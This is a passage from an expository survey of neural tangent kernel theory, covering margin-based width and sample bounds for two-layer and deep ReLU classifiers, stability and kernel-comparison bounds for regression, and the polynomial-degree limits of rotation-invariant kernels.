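The reference network uses the initial activations, but some of these change during training. If the activations are held fixed, the network's output is linear in the hidden weights. Let F be the average training loss over the examples, and let F_t(W) be the same loss computed with weights W and the activations of step t. F and F_t are equal at the weights of step t.

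Suppose that no neuron has moved further than R = 4ρ/(γ√m). As in the regression proof, only a fraction of order R of the neurons can then have switched on or off for a given input. Each of these contributes at most R/√m to the output of the initial weights, so the switches change that output by about √m R² = 16ρ²/(γ²√m). The reference network has room of order ργ. The change uses up only a quarter of ργ when

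m ≥ 4096ρ²/γ⁶,

which is the width condition in the theorem. Since ρ is itself of order 1/γ, the width is of order 1/γ⁸, up to logarithms. At this width F_t(W*) stays below ε/4 at every step.

### Comparing the iterates with the reference

The next step comes from online convex optimisation, the study of methods that choose a point in each round and then incur a convex loss, which may differ from round to round. Its guarantees compare the total loss with that of one fixed point. Here the loss in round t is F_t and the fixed point is W*. Expanding the square after one gradient step gives

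‖W(t+1) − W*‖² = ‖W(t) − W*‖² − 2η∇F·(W(t) − W*) + η²‖∇F‖².

Convexity makes the inner product at least F(W(t)) − F_t(W*). The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 or the loss itself, so ‖∇F‖² is at most F(W(t)). For any step size η up to 1, therefore,

ηF(W(t)) ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² + 2ηF_t(W*).

Summing this over T steps cancels all the distances except the initial and final ones. The initial distance is at most ρ, so the average training loss is at most ρ²/(ηT) + ε/2. This is at most ε after T = 2ρ²/(ηε) steps.

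The proof must still show that no neuron leaves the radius R. A crude bound on the movement would grow with the number of steps, which is of order 1/ε, so the width would also have to grow polynomially in 1/ε. Ji and Telgarsky avoid this by tracking Q(t), the average slope of the loss at step t, as in the classical analysis of the perceptron. Every step moves the weights along U by at least a constant times ηγQ(t), while the comparison above keeps them within √2ρ of W*. The sum of all ηQ(t) is therefore at most 4ρ/γ. Each neuron moves at most 1/√m times this sum, and therefore at most R.

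For the two inputs at 60 degrees with opposite labels, the theorem requires about 37 billion neurons to reach a loss of 0.01 with 90% probability, more than the 1.3 billion in the original regression proof. But if the data set grew to a million examples and γ stayed at 1/3, the requirement would rise only to 63 billion, whereas a width proportional to n⁶ would grow by a factor of about 10³⁴.

### From training loss to test error

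For test error, Ji and Telgarsky require the margin inequality to hold for almost every example from the data distribution. This excludes noisy labels, so the best predictor makes no errors. A misclassified example has a slope of at least 1/2, so the test error is at most twice the expected slope. The average slope on the training set is at most the training loss, and the proof bounds the gap between this average and the expected slope by the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose neurons' weights lie within R of their initial values. This complexity is of order √m R/√n = 4ρ/(γ√n). The width m cancels, so the bound does not get worse as the network gets wider.

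Reaching a test error of ε then takes 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples, up to logarithms. For one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example once, 1/(γ²ε) are enough. Each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the current network's test performance, so the proof needs no complexity bound. The sum of the slopes stays of order 1/γ², up to logarithms, however many examples arrive. The guarantee covers the test error averaged over the networks produced during training. With γ = 0.1 and a target error of 1%, the first bound gives 10⁸ examples and the one-pass bound gives 10⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms.

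The gap between these numbers comes from the analysis. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved an expected test loss of order 1/(nγ²) for ordinary gradient descent, again at a width of order γ⁻⁸ up to logarithms. They use the comparison inequality to show that the weights as a whole stay within order 1/γ of the reference network. For each input, they treat the few neurons that might switch on or off separately from the rest, whose contribution to the output is linear in the weights. This linear part has complexity of order 1/(γ√n) instead of 1/(γ²√n). When the training loss is close to zero and the loss function is smooth, the gap between training and test loss scales with the square of the complexity, which gives 1/(nγ²). This rate is optimal up to logarithms. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Generalization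 and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, had already reached it for smooth nonlinearities through algorithmic stability.

### Random labels destroy the margin

The width is polylogarithmic in n only if γ stays fixed as n grows, and whether it does depends on the labels. For any non-negative weights q_i that sum to 1, γ² is at most Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j y_i y_j H∞_ij. If all the weights are 1/n and the labels are random signs, the terms with i ≠ j average to zero, and the expected value of the sum is 1/(2n). By Markov's inequality, γ is then at most √(5/n) with probability at least 0.9. (Ji and Telgarsky's own statement has the smaller constant 1/√(20n) for the kernel margin, but this cannot be right, because n orthogonal inputs have a kernel margin of exactly 1/√(2n) for any labels.)

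When γ² is of order 1/n, the bound on test error grows like √n and is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. The theorem can still guarantee a low training loss, but the required width γ⁻⁸ is then at least of order n⁴, as large as in the regression results.

A small example by Munteanu and colleagues has the same scaling. Its inputs are the d coordinate directions and their negatives, so n = 2d, and the margin is 1/(2√d) = 1/√(2n) for any labels. They also show that the margin γ is zero for every odd d when the inputs are all the corners of a d-dimensional cube and the label is the parity of the number of negative coordinates. The corners come in opposite pairs, so some of these inputs are parallel.

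### Noisy XOR

The noisy XOR distribution, which Colin Wei and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an example with a strong link between inputs and labels. Before scaling, the first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for label +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for label −1. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs that do not affect the label. Dividing all coordinates by √(d−1) then gives the input unit length. No linear classifier can solve this problem, because both classes have the same mean.

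Ji and Telgarsky's separator depends only on the first two coordinates of a neuron's initial weights, z_1 and z_2. If |z_1| is larger, the neuron moves along the first axis in the direction of z_1's sign. If |z_2| is larger, it moves along the second axis, against the sign of z_2. They prove that this gives a margin of at least 1/(60d), and a direct calculation for large d gives about 0.23/d.

The margin contains two factors of order 1/√d. The informative coordinate has size 1/√(d−1), so moving along it changes the pre-activation by only that much. The second factor arises because the noise coordinates usually determine whether a neuron is active. The sign of z_1 matters only if the noise contributes less than |z_1|, which has probability of order 1/√d.

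The distribution contains 2^d different inputs, so n can grow exponentially in d while 1/γ grows only like log n. One-pass stochastic gradient descent needs about 1/γ² examples for a fixed accuracy, which is d² up to logarithmic factors. Wei and colleagues proved that every classifier based on the infinite-width tangent kernel needs at least order d² examples, so the margin gives the right sample size for these kernel methods.

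Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, trained two-layer networks with 128 neurons on this distribution and found a test error of about 0.15d²/n. They varied n with d fixed at 6, and d with n fixed at 64. With d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, so that part of the experiment is closer to memorising a list than to learning in high dimension. Still, the experiment shows the predicted scaling at a width far below γ⁻⁸.

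The example also shows why this kind of proof needs a width that depends on γ. If m is at most √(d−2)/4 and d is at least 20, then with probability at least 1/2 no choice of weights on the initial tangent features separates four inputs that share the same noise coordinates. With so few neurons, it is likely that none switches between active and inactive across the four inputs. The features are then linear on these inputs, which no linear classifier can separate. The proof therefore needs a width at least of order 1/√γ. A narrower network might still succeed if training changes its features.

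### How the width depends on the margin

Munteanu and colleagues reduced the sufficient width from γ⁻⁸ log n to γ⁻² log n. They use coupled initialisation and multiply the initial weights by a very large constant. The weights are then so large that, with high probability, no neuron switches on or off for any training input during the whole run, and the tangent features stay exactly constant. All the conditions from the linearisation disappear, and the width has to be large enough only for the separator's average over m neurons to be accurate:

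m ≥ 16 log(2n/δ)/γ².

For the two inputs at 60 degrees with opposite labels, the sufficient width is about 690 neurons instead of 37 billion, but the initial weights must be about 300 million times larger than usual. The theorem therefore applies to an extreme form of lazy training and does not show that 690 neurons are enough with initial weights of the usual size.

Their lower bounds use points whose labels alternate around a circle, for which γ is of order 1/n. Classifying these points takes order n neurons, so a width of order 1/γ is necessary in general. The stronger lower bounds apply only to particular methods of proof.

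| Width | Status | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| γ⁻⁸ log n | Sufficient | Ordinary random start |
| γ⁻² log n | Sufficient | Coupled start with very large weights |
| γ⁻¹ | Necessary | Nothing about training or proof |
| γ⁻¹ log n | Necessary | The initial tangent features must separate the data |
| γ⁻² log n | Necessary | The proof must also build its separator by evaluating v at the random neurons |

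The extra logarithm in γ⁻¹ log n comes from the coupon collector problem, in which it takes about n log n random draws to collect all n coupons. Munteanu and colleagues divide the circle into n/4 groups of four neighbouring points. Each group needs a neuron that switches somewhere inside it, and a random neuron does so with probability 6/n. The bound γ⁻² log n holds because the terms in the separator's average vary so much on this data set that Hoeffding's inequality cannot be improved.

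In two dimensions, a better separator reduces the sufficient width to γ⁻¹ log n, but the construction gives no improvement in three or more dimensions. Munteanu and colleagues conjecture that order 1/γ² neurons are necessary in general, up to logarithmic factors. Their candidate for a hard dataset is a set of 1/γ² random points with random labels in about log(1/γ) dimensions. If its margin is of order γ, a network that classifies it must store 1/γ² random bits, which requires nearly as many neurons.

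### Deep classifiers

With two layers, the loss F_t is convex because only one layer of weights changes. In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply each other, so the output is not linear in them even with fixed activations. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2019) showed in *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* that the proof still works if the output is only approximately linear near the initial weights, with a moderate error. They assume that some network within distance B/m^α of the initial weights has loss below ε on every example. Gradient descent then reaches a training loss of 3ε in about L²B²/ε steps, where L is the depth.

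The exponent α sets the output scale, which matches the 1/√m scaling of the kernel regime at α = 1/2 and would match the 1/m scaling at α = 0. The theorem covers 0 < α ≤ 1/2 and requires a width that is polynomial in L and B to the power 1/α, times logarithms of n. For a fixed margin, B grows only logarithmically in n and 1/ε. The power 1/α diverges as α approaches zero, so the theorem does not cover the 1/m scaling, at which every neuron moves substantially. An earlier proof for deep networks by Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu required a width of order ε⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ for an error of 1%.

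In October 2025, Li and colleagues improved the required width and the rate for deep ReLU networks at the usual kernel scaling. Within distance B of the initial weights, they bound the error of the linear approximation by order L^(8/3)B^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to logarithms. The reference network is at a distance of order 1/γ, so keeping the error below a constant requires a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, compared with L²²/γ⁸ in Chen and colleagues' analysis. At this width, the training loss falls as 1/(γ²T) after T steps.

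Their bound on the average test loss over the training run is L⁶/(nγ²), which has the optimal dependence on n and γ. Keeping the dependence on depth polynomial requires limiting how much the output changes near initialisation for every possible input. Bounding one layer at a time would introduce an exponential factor, so they control the network on a very fine grid of inputs and compare every other input with its nearest grid point. The grid has exponentially many points, but their number affects the required width only logarithmically.

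| Result | Network | Width for the test bound | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | Two-layer ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²√n) |
| Lei and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU | 1/γ⁸ | 1/(γ²n) |
| Li and colleagues | Deep ReLU | n³dL¹⁶/γ⁸ | L⁶/(γ²n) |

The table omits constants and logarithms. For deep networks, the test-loss theorem requires n³d times the width of the training-loss theorem, so the width is again polynomial in the sample size. Li and colleagues leave open whether their complexity estimate can hold at a polylogarithmic width. With ten layers and γ = 0.1, the test bound falls below 1 only once n exceeds 10⁸, and at that sample size the required width for 100-dimensional inputs is about 10⁵⁰. In a 2025 proof by Taheri and colleagues for smooth deep networks, the test bound depends on n and γ in the same way and the width does not depend on n. However, the bound grows exponentially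 with depth, and the width is 1/γ^(6L+4), or 10⁶⁴ in this example.

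## From fitting the data to test error in regression

In regression the labels are real numbers and often noisy, so a proof cannot start from a margin. The convergence theorem for the squared loss does not help with test error, because it also holds for random labels. Researchers have accounted for the labels by measuring how far training moves the weights, or how much the trained network depends on any single example. A more recent approach shows that the network predicts nearly the same values as kernel regression, then derives the network's test error from that of kernel regression.

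### Labels that training fits quickly

Arora and colleagues first used the labels to sharpen the convergence theorem. Suppose that the kernel stayed at H∞ and the network's output started at zero. Each step of gradient descent would then multiply the error along v_i, the i-th eigenvector of H∞, by 1 − ηλ_i, where λ_i is its eigenvalue. They proved that a wide enough network follows this path to within any tolerance ε. After every number of steps k,

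‖y − u(k)‖ = √(Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)²) ± ε.

The speed of training now depends on every eigenvalue, weighted by how much of the label vector lies along its eigenvector, so gradient descent fits labels quickly if they lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

The initial weights must be small, with a standard deviation κ of order εδ/√n instead of 1. For ReLU, this shrinks the initial output by the factor κ but leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, because whether a neuron is active depends only on the sign of w_r·x. But neurons with small weights switch on and off more easily, so the required width grows like 1/κ² and is of order n⁸/(λ0⁴δ⁶ε⁴).

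Arora and colleagues compared true and random labels on two classes each from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images and 10,000 neurons. The eigenvalues of H∞ fell off fast. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, whereas random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them, and training was faster on the true labels. Training was extremely slow when they used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the label vector. This dependence on the eigenvectors explains why the networks in the random-label experiment took longer to fit random labels than true ones.

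### From total movement to test error

The same calculation shows how far the weights travel. Let Z be the matrix whose n columns are the initial tangent features of the training inputs, so that H(0) = ZᵀZ. With fixed features and zero initial output, step k changes the weights by ηZ(I − ηH(0))^k y, where I is the identity matrix. Summing this geometric series over all steps gives a total change of ZH(0)⁻¹y. Its squared length is

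B² = yᵀH(0)⁻¹ZᵀZH(0)⁻¹y = yᵀH(0)⁻¹y ≈ yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y.

This is also the squared RKHS norm of the smoothest function that fits the data, as measured by the kernel.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the labels (1, 1) have squared length 2 and lie along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 2/3, so yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = 2/(2/3) = 3. For the labels (1, −1), the eigenvalue is 1/3 and yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y = 6. The weights therefore move about 1.7 and 2.4 respectively, while the movement bound in the convergence proof is 12 in both cases. The difference between labels is much larger for the two inputs 0.01 radians apart, where yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is about 2 for equal labels and about 1,260 for opposite ones.

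To turn this distance into a bound on test error, Arora and colleagues used the Rademacher complexity of all networks that training could reach within it. For a class of functions f, this measure of how well the class can match random signs is

(1/n) E[sup_f Σ_i ε_i f(x_i)],

where the ε_i are the signs. In the linearised network, the reachable functions are f(x) = Φ(x)·V with ‖V‖ ≤ B. The best match to given signs has V pointing along Σ_i ε_i Φ(x_i), so the supremum is B times the length of that vector. The cross terms cancel on average, and each ‖Φ(x_i)‖² is about 1/2, so this length is about √(n/2) and the complexity is at most B/√(2n). In the real ReLU network some neurons switch on or off, which adds terms of order 1/√m.

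By a standard theorem, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a term for the random choice of examples. This holds for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the prediction. After training, the training loss is close to zero, so with probability at least 1 − δ the test loss is at most

√(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) + O(√(log(n/(λ0δ))/n)).

The width does not appear in the bound, although the theorem requires the width to be polynomial in n, 1/λ0 and 1/δ. For labels ±1, the same expression bounds the share of misclassified examples. One can compute the bound from the training data before training the network.

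When the labels are random signs, the mean of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of H∞. The eigenvalues average 1/2, so this sum is at least 2n and the bound is typically 2 or more, which is vacuous. In a second experiment on the same image classes, Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, and the quantity √(2 yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y / n) almost matched the trend of the test error.

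### Targets that the bound covers

If yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y stays below some number M however many examples arrive, then about M/ε² examples are enough for a test loss of ε. Arora and colleagues prove this for targets of the form α(b·x)^p, where b is a fixed vector and p is 1 or an even number. In that case

√(yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y) ≤ 3p|α| ‖b‖^p.

For sums of such targets, the right-hand sides are summed. A linear target with ‖b‖ = 1 has M = 9, so the main term of the bound falls to 0.1 with 1,800 examples.

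Odd powers above 1 are missing because the kernel, s/4 + s·arcsin(s)/(2π) with s = x·x′, has only s and even powers of s in its power series. Adding a constant input coordinate, which acts as a bias, introduces the missing powers.

The bound can be large even for simple targets. For the product x_1x_2 of two coordinates, it gives M = 36. But this product is typically of size 1/d on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A target with values of order 1 is therefore about d·x_1x_2, which raises M to 36d². This matches the d² growth in the number of examples that the tangent kernel needs for noisy XOR.

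With noisy labels, the bound does not fall to zero as n grows. Independent noise of variance σ² adds σ² times the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of H∞ to the mean of yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y. This added term is at least 2σ²n, so the bound stays at 2σ or higher. In a fixed dimension the bound even grows with n, because most eigenvalues of H∞ shrink. The theorem requires training until the network fits every label, including the noise. A useful bound for noisy regression has to allow training to stop earlier.

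### Replacing one training example

Algorithmic stability measures how much the trained network changes if one replaces a single training example. Let W be the trained weights, and W^(i) the weights after the same training with example i replaced by a fresh one, z_i′. The expected gap between test and training loss is then exactly

(1/n) Σ_i E[loss of W on z_i′ − loss of W^(i) on z_i′],

because z_i′ is a new example for W but a training example for W^(i). If the two networks are nearly identical, the gap is small, however many functions the network could represent.

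Earlier stability bounds did not work for neural networks. Some ensured stability by shrinking the step size so quickly that the training loss hardly fell. Others assumed gradient dominance, but for random inputs they give a generalisation gap of order 1/d, which does not shrink with more data. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) instead used the near-convexity of wide networks, an idea from *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses* (2021).

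Consider two copies of a network trained on data sets that differ in one example. The loss is now averaged over the examples, so the differing example pushes the copies apart by only order η/n per step. The other examples give both copies the same loss function. If this function were convex, a small enough gradient step on it could not move the copies further apart. If its Hessian has eigenvalues as low as −c, a step can multiply the distance between them by 1 + ηc, and T steps can multiply it by exp(cηT).

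The Hessian of the squared loss is the sum of two parts. The first consists of products of first derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues, so all the negative curvature comes from the second, which consists of the prediction errors times the network's second derivatives. These second derivatives are of order 1/√m, as in the gradient-dominance proofs, so the loss gets closer to convex as the network widens.

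Richards and Kuzborskij show that the distance between the two copies is at most of order √(ηT), which bounds c by order √(ηT/m). The growth factor exp(cηT) therefore stays bounded if m is at least of order (ηT)³. The same near-convexity bounds the training loss, but the error from negative curvature in that bound, which is of order (ηT)^(3/2)/√m, must be smaller than 1/(ηT). This raises the required width to order (ηT)⁵.

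At that width, the expected test loss is at most

(1 + C(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n)) × min_W {training loss of W + O(‖W − W(0)‖²/(ηT))},

where C is a constant. The minimum is small if some network fits the data well and lies close to the initial weights. With a constant step size, √n steps and a width of order n^(5/2), the test loss without noise falls like 1/√n times the squared distance to the nearest network that fits the data. With label noise, it approaches the noise level at the rate 1/√n, provided that the best network stays at a fixed distance from the start. More training helps without noise. After order n steps the rate is 1/n, at a width of order n⁵.

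Inserting the linearised solution, whose squared distance from the initial weights is yᵀ(H∞)⁻¹y, and setting ηT = n recovers the bound of Arora and colleagues up to logarithmic factors, but for the squared loss and therefore without the square root. The new bound can be smaller because it takes the minimum over all networks, and it holds for any initial weights, not only random ones.

The proof never uses a kernel, but the result still applies only within the kernel regime. The weights move a distance of order at most √(ηT), and because the second derivatives are of order 1/√m, the tangent features change by at most order √(ηT/m). At a width of (ηT)⁵ this change is of order (ηT)⁻², which is tiny for long training. The result also excludes ReLU, because its kink rules out a bound on the Hessian, and it covers a network of given width only up to a limited training time.

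Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the width to order (ηT)³. Their main improvement is a better estimate of how far apart the two copies drift, now only order (ηT)^(3/2)/n. At ηT = √n this is n^(−1/4), whereas the earlier estimate grows like n^(1/4). They also showed that the weights stay closer to a good reference network. Ignoring constants, the width for a rate of n^(−1/2) with 10,000 examples falls from 10¹⁰ to 10⁶. Stochastic gradient descent achieves the same rate with order n single-example gradients instead of n^(3/2). If some network of the given width has zero test loss, the rate improves to 1/n, at a width of order n³.

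*Generalization Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) extends the stability analysis to three-layer networks. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) applies it to deep networks trained with stochastic Gauss-Newton, which uses approximate curvature as well as gradients.

### The best rate for kernel regression

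With noisy labels, the stability bounds give a rate of at best n^(−1/2), even when the target is very smooth. Kernel regression can achieve a faster rate, which is known exactly and depends on two exponents.

Let μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ ... be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole input distribution. For large n, the leading ones are about 1/n times the leading eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Let c_i be the component of the target along the i-th eigenfunction. The target satisfies a source condition with exponent β if

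Σ_i c_i²/μ_i^(2β) is finite.

A larger β means the target has less weight on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, so it is smoother with respect to the kernel. At β = 1/2 the sum is the squared RKHS norm, and the condition holds exactly when the target lies in the RKHS.

The second exponent, γ_eff, describes the kernel and the inputs. (The usual symbol is γ, which here stands for the margin.) The effective dimension at level s is Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + s). Each term is close to 1 if μ_i is far above s and close to 0 if μ_i is far below s, so the sum roughly counts the eigenvalues above s. The assumption is that the effective dimension grows no faster than s^(−γ_eff) as s shrinks. Every bounded kernel satisfies this with γ_eff = 1, and a kernel with finitely many features has γ_eff = 0. For the two-layer ReLU kernel with inputs uniform on the sphere, μ_i falls like i^(−d/(d−1)), which gives γ_eff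 = (d − 1)/d, or 0.9 in ten dimensions.

Kernel gradient descent starts from the zero function and at each step adds a multiple of K(x, x_i) for every example, in proportion to the current error on it. After T steps it has fitted mainly the components with μ_i above 1/(ηT), which has two consequences for the test error:

- The components it has not yet fitted contribute at most order (ηT)^(−2β), by the source condition.
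- It has fitted noise along roughly (ηT)^γ_eff components, each of which costs order 1/n.

Training longer lowers the first error and raises the second. They are equal when ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ_eff)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(−2β/(2β+γ_eff)).

This rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over all problems with the same two exponents. Caponnetto and De Vito showed this in 2007 for targets in the RKHS. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reviews later results, which also give the error for every other stopping time.

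### From the kernel to a finite deep network

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, carry this rate over to deep networks. They compare a network of L hidden layers and width m after T steps with kernel gradient descent after the same number of steps. The kernel is the infinite-width one, and the nonlinearity is smooth and bounded. The mean squared difference between the two predictions is at most of order

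C^L d(ηT)⁴/m,

up to logarithms, where C is a constant that depends on the nonlinearity. The proof inserts two predictors between the network and the kernel:

1. The network is close to its own linearisation around the initial weights. The squared distance that the weights have moved after k steps is at most 4ηk, and the second derivatives are small in this region. The squared gap is of order (ηT)³/m.
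2. The linearised network is close to gradient descent with the finite network's initial kernel, K^m. The squared gap is of order (ηT)⁴/m.
3. Gradient descent with K^m is close to gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel K. If the two kernels differ by at most ε anywhere, the predictions differ by at most order (ηT)²ε.

The square in the third step arises because the difference between the kernels adds an error at every training step, and this error changes the residuals that drive all later training steps.

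The third step requires the finite and infinite kernels to be close for every pair of possible inputs, because the test error involves inputs outside the training set. The convergence proofs required this only for the n² training pairs. Zhou and colleagues prove that in each layer the two kernels differ by at most order C^L√(d/m), up to logarithmic factors, for all pairs at once. They use a fine grid of inputs, as in the proof for deep classifiers, and the size of the grid accounts for the factor √d. The argument doesn't use any eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, so λ0 does not appear in the result.

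*On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) had already proved that deep networks converge to kernel regression uniformly over inputs. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* obtains nearly the same dependence on width for the output of trained two-layer networks. At a given test point, the squared distance between the distribution of the output and its Gaussian limit is of order log(m)/m, where m is the width.

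Earlier proofs of optimal rates were for two-layer networks. They worked in the RKHS of the random finite-width kernel and had to show that its effective dimension matches that of the infinite-width kernel. This is manageable with one hidden layer, because the kernel is a sum of independent contributions from the neurons. In a deep network, each neuron's contribution also depends on the weights in other layers. Comparing directly with the infinite-width kernel avoids this problem.

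For the rate to survive, the gap must be no larger than the kernel's own excess risk. Inserting the optimal stopping time gives a width of

m of order C^L d n^((2β+4)/(2β+γ_eff)),

and the theorem holds whenever 2β + γ_eff > 1. For a target in the RKHS and no assumption on the eigenvalues, β = 1/2 and γ_eff = 1. The excess risk then falls like n^(−1/2) after about n^(1/2) steps, at a width of order d·n^(5/2). With 10,000 examples in ten dimensions, that is 100 steps and 10¹¹ neurons per layer, with constants and the factor C^L dropped. A smoother target needs less. For β = 1 the rate is n^(−2/3) and the width d·n², because training stops sooner. Stochastic gradient descent reaches the same rates with somewhat wider networks, d·n³ in the first example.

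### The same rate for ReLU, and for two layers

The companion paper by Zhou and colleagues proves the same optimal rate for deep ReLU networks. The width it requires grows only polynomially with depth, whereas the theorem for smooth activations has an exponential factor C^L. But the required width grows much faster with n. The kink in ReLU makes the kernels differ by order m^(−1/6) instead of m^(−1/2), so the squared gap shrinks like m^(−1/3) and the width must be roughly the cube of what a squared gap of order 1/m would need.

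For two-layer smooth networks, Nitanda and Suzuki first reached the optimal rate with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, at a width exponential in n. Mike Nguyen and Nicole Mücke later proved this rate for gradient descent at a polynomial width. Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak obtained nearly optimal rates with deep networks under a classical smoothness assumption, but their predictor is a weighted sum of small networks whose number grows with n.

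All results in the following table give an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) for noisy labels. The kernel results use β = 1/2 and γ_eff = 1. The stability results assume that the best network of the given width lies at a fixed distance from the initialisation, and their excess risk is relative to that network.

| Result | Network | Width | n = 10,000, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij (stability) | Two-layer, smooth | n^(5/2) | 10¹⁰ |
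| Lei, Jin and Ying (stability) | Two-layer, smooth | n^(3/2) | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen and Mücke (kernel) | Two-layer, smooth | d⁵n^(1/2) | 10⁷ |
| Zhou and colleagues (kernel) | Deep, smooth | d·n^(5/2) | 10¹¹ |
| Zhou and colleagues, companion paper (kernel) | Deep, ReLU | n^(15/2) | 10³⁰ |

The widths omit constants, logarithms and all factors that depend on depth.

Zhou and colleagues trained smooth networks of width 64, 128, 256 and 512 on inputs from the unit sphere in five dimensions. The target was a polynomial of degree two with a dominant linear term. Over five runs, the wider networks stayed closer to kernel gradient descent, moved less from their initial weights and had test errors closer to the kernel's. After a short initial phase, the gap between network and kernel shrank during training, whereas the bound grows like (ηT)⁴. With constants dropped, the bound at width 512 exceeds 1 once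 ηT is larger than about 3. The bound correctly decreases with the width m, but it is very loose for long training times.

### What a random initial output costs

The kernel theorems for deep networks use coupled initialisation, which matters for test error. Kernel gradient descent is linear, so starting from a random function f_0 is the same as starting from zero, learning the target minus f_0, and adding f_0 back at the end. Without coupling, training therefore has to cancel f_0, which is a rough function.

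In *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Chen, Li and Lin (2024) proved that, for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, the infinite-width f_0 satisfies the source condition only for β below 3/(2(d + 1)). The excess risk is then at least of order n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. At this rate, halving the error in ten dimensions takes about 20 times as many examples, compared with four times at the rate n^(−1/2). Networks in practice start with a nonzero output and still predict well, which Chen, Li and Lin take as a sign that kernel theory may not fully explain their performance.

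In deep networks, coupled initialisation makes the paired neurons in the last hidden layer cancel each other whatever input they receive, so at the start the output does not depend on the weights of the earlier layers. The tangent features for those weights are therefore zero, and the kernel in both deep theorems comes from the last hidden layer alone. In the networks these theorems cover, depth affects the kernel, but to leading order the earlier layers act as fixed random features and only the last hidden layer learns.

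### As good as the kernel, and no better

If the network's predictions are within a small distance of the kernel's, its error can be neither much larger nor much smaller than the kernel's. So at the widths the theorem requires, if the kernel learns a target slowly, the network does too.

Minimax optimality does not change this, because the kernel's eigenfunctions define the class of problems over which the rate is optimal. A target can be simple in a way that these eigenfunctions do not capture, for example by depending on a single unknown direction in a high-dimensional input. It may then have a very small β, and other methods could need far fewer examples than the kernel.

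## What a fixed kernel cannot learn efficiently

Index models are the standard test cases for the weaknesses that a network in the kernel regime shares with its kernel. A single-index model is a target of the form f(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index model has the form f(x) = g(u_1·x, ..., u_r·x), where the number of unknown directions r is much smaller than the input dimension d. A single neuron σ(w·x) is a single-index model, and noisy XOR, whose label depends only on the first two coordinates, is a multi-index model with r = 2.

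If u were known, one could project the inputs onto it and fit g in one dimension, with a number of examples that does not depend on d. Since u has only d coordinates, not much more than d examples might be enough to learn the target when u is unknown. The tangent kernel starts with no information about u, because the distribution of the random Gaussian weights is the same in every direction.

### One polynomial degree at a time

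Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) quantified this limitation of fixed kernels in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. Their inputs are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, so each coordinate has variance 1. Their kernels are rotation-invariant, meaning K(x, x′) does not change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. The tangent kernel of every fully connected network with independent Gaussian initial weights has this property, whatever the network's depth.

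On the sphere in d dimensions, any target with finite variance is a sum of orthogonal polynomial components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the sample size n is well above d^k and well below d^(k+1), then as d grows, kernel ridge regression (kernel regression with a penalty on the RKHS norm) learns the components up to degree k almost perfectly and almost nothing of the others. The lower bound on the error covers every predictor of the form Σ_i a_i K(x, x_i), so changing the loss, penalty or stopping time cannot improve on it. It also holds for each fixed target, whereas minimax rates describe the worst target in a class.

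An example is the cubic f(x) = (u·x)³ − 3u·x. Subtracting 3u·x removes nearly all of the linear part, so the function is almost entirely of degree three. A rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn it, which is 10⁹ when d = 1,000, even though the unknown direction u has only 1,000 coordinates. With far fewer examples, the kernel does no better than always predicting zero. The tangent kernel of a ReLU network without biases cannot learn this target from any number of examples, because the kernel's power series has no odd powers above the first.

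### Why symmetry makes the direction expensive

The polynomials of degree k that are orthogonal to all lower degrees form a space of dimension B, which is about d^k/k!. For d = 1,000 and k = 3, B is about 167 million. Rotations map this space to itself, so a rotation-invariant kernel has the same eigenvalue for every function in it. The cubic along u therefore has the same eigenvalue as the cubic along any other direction. The eigenvalues of a bounded kernel have a bounded sum, so each of these B eigenvalues is at most of order 1/B. Kernel regression on n samples fits mainly the components with eigenvalues above about 1/n, so it needs n of order d^k to learn a function in this space.

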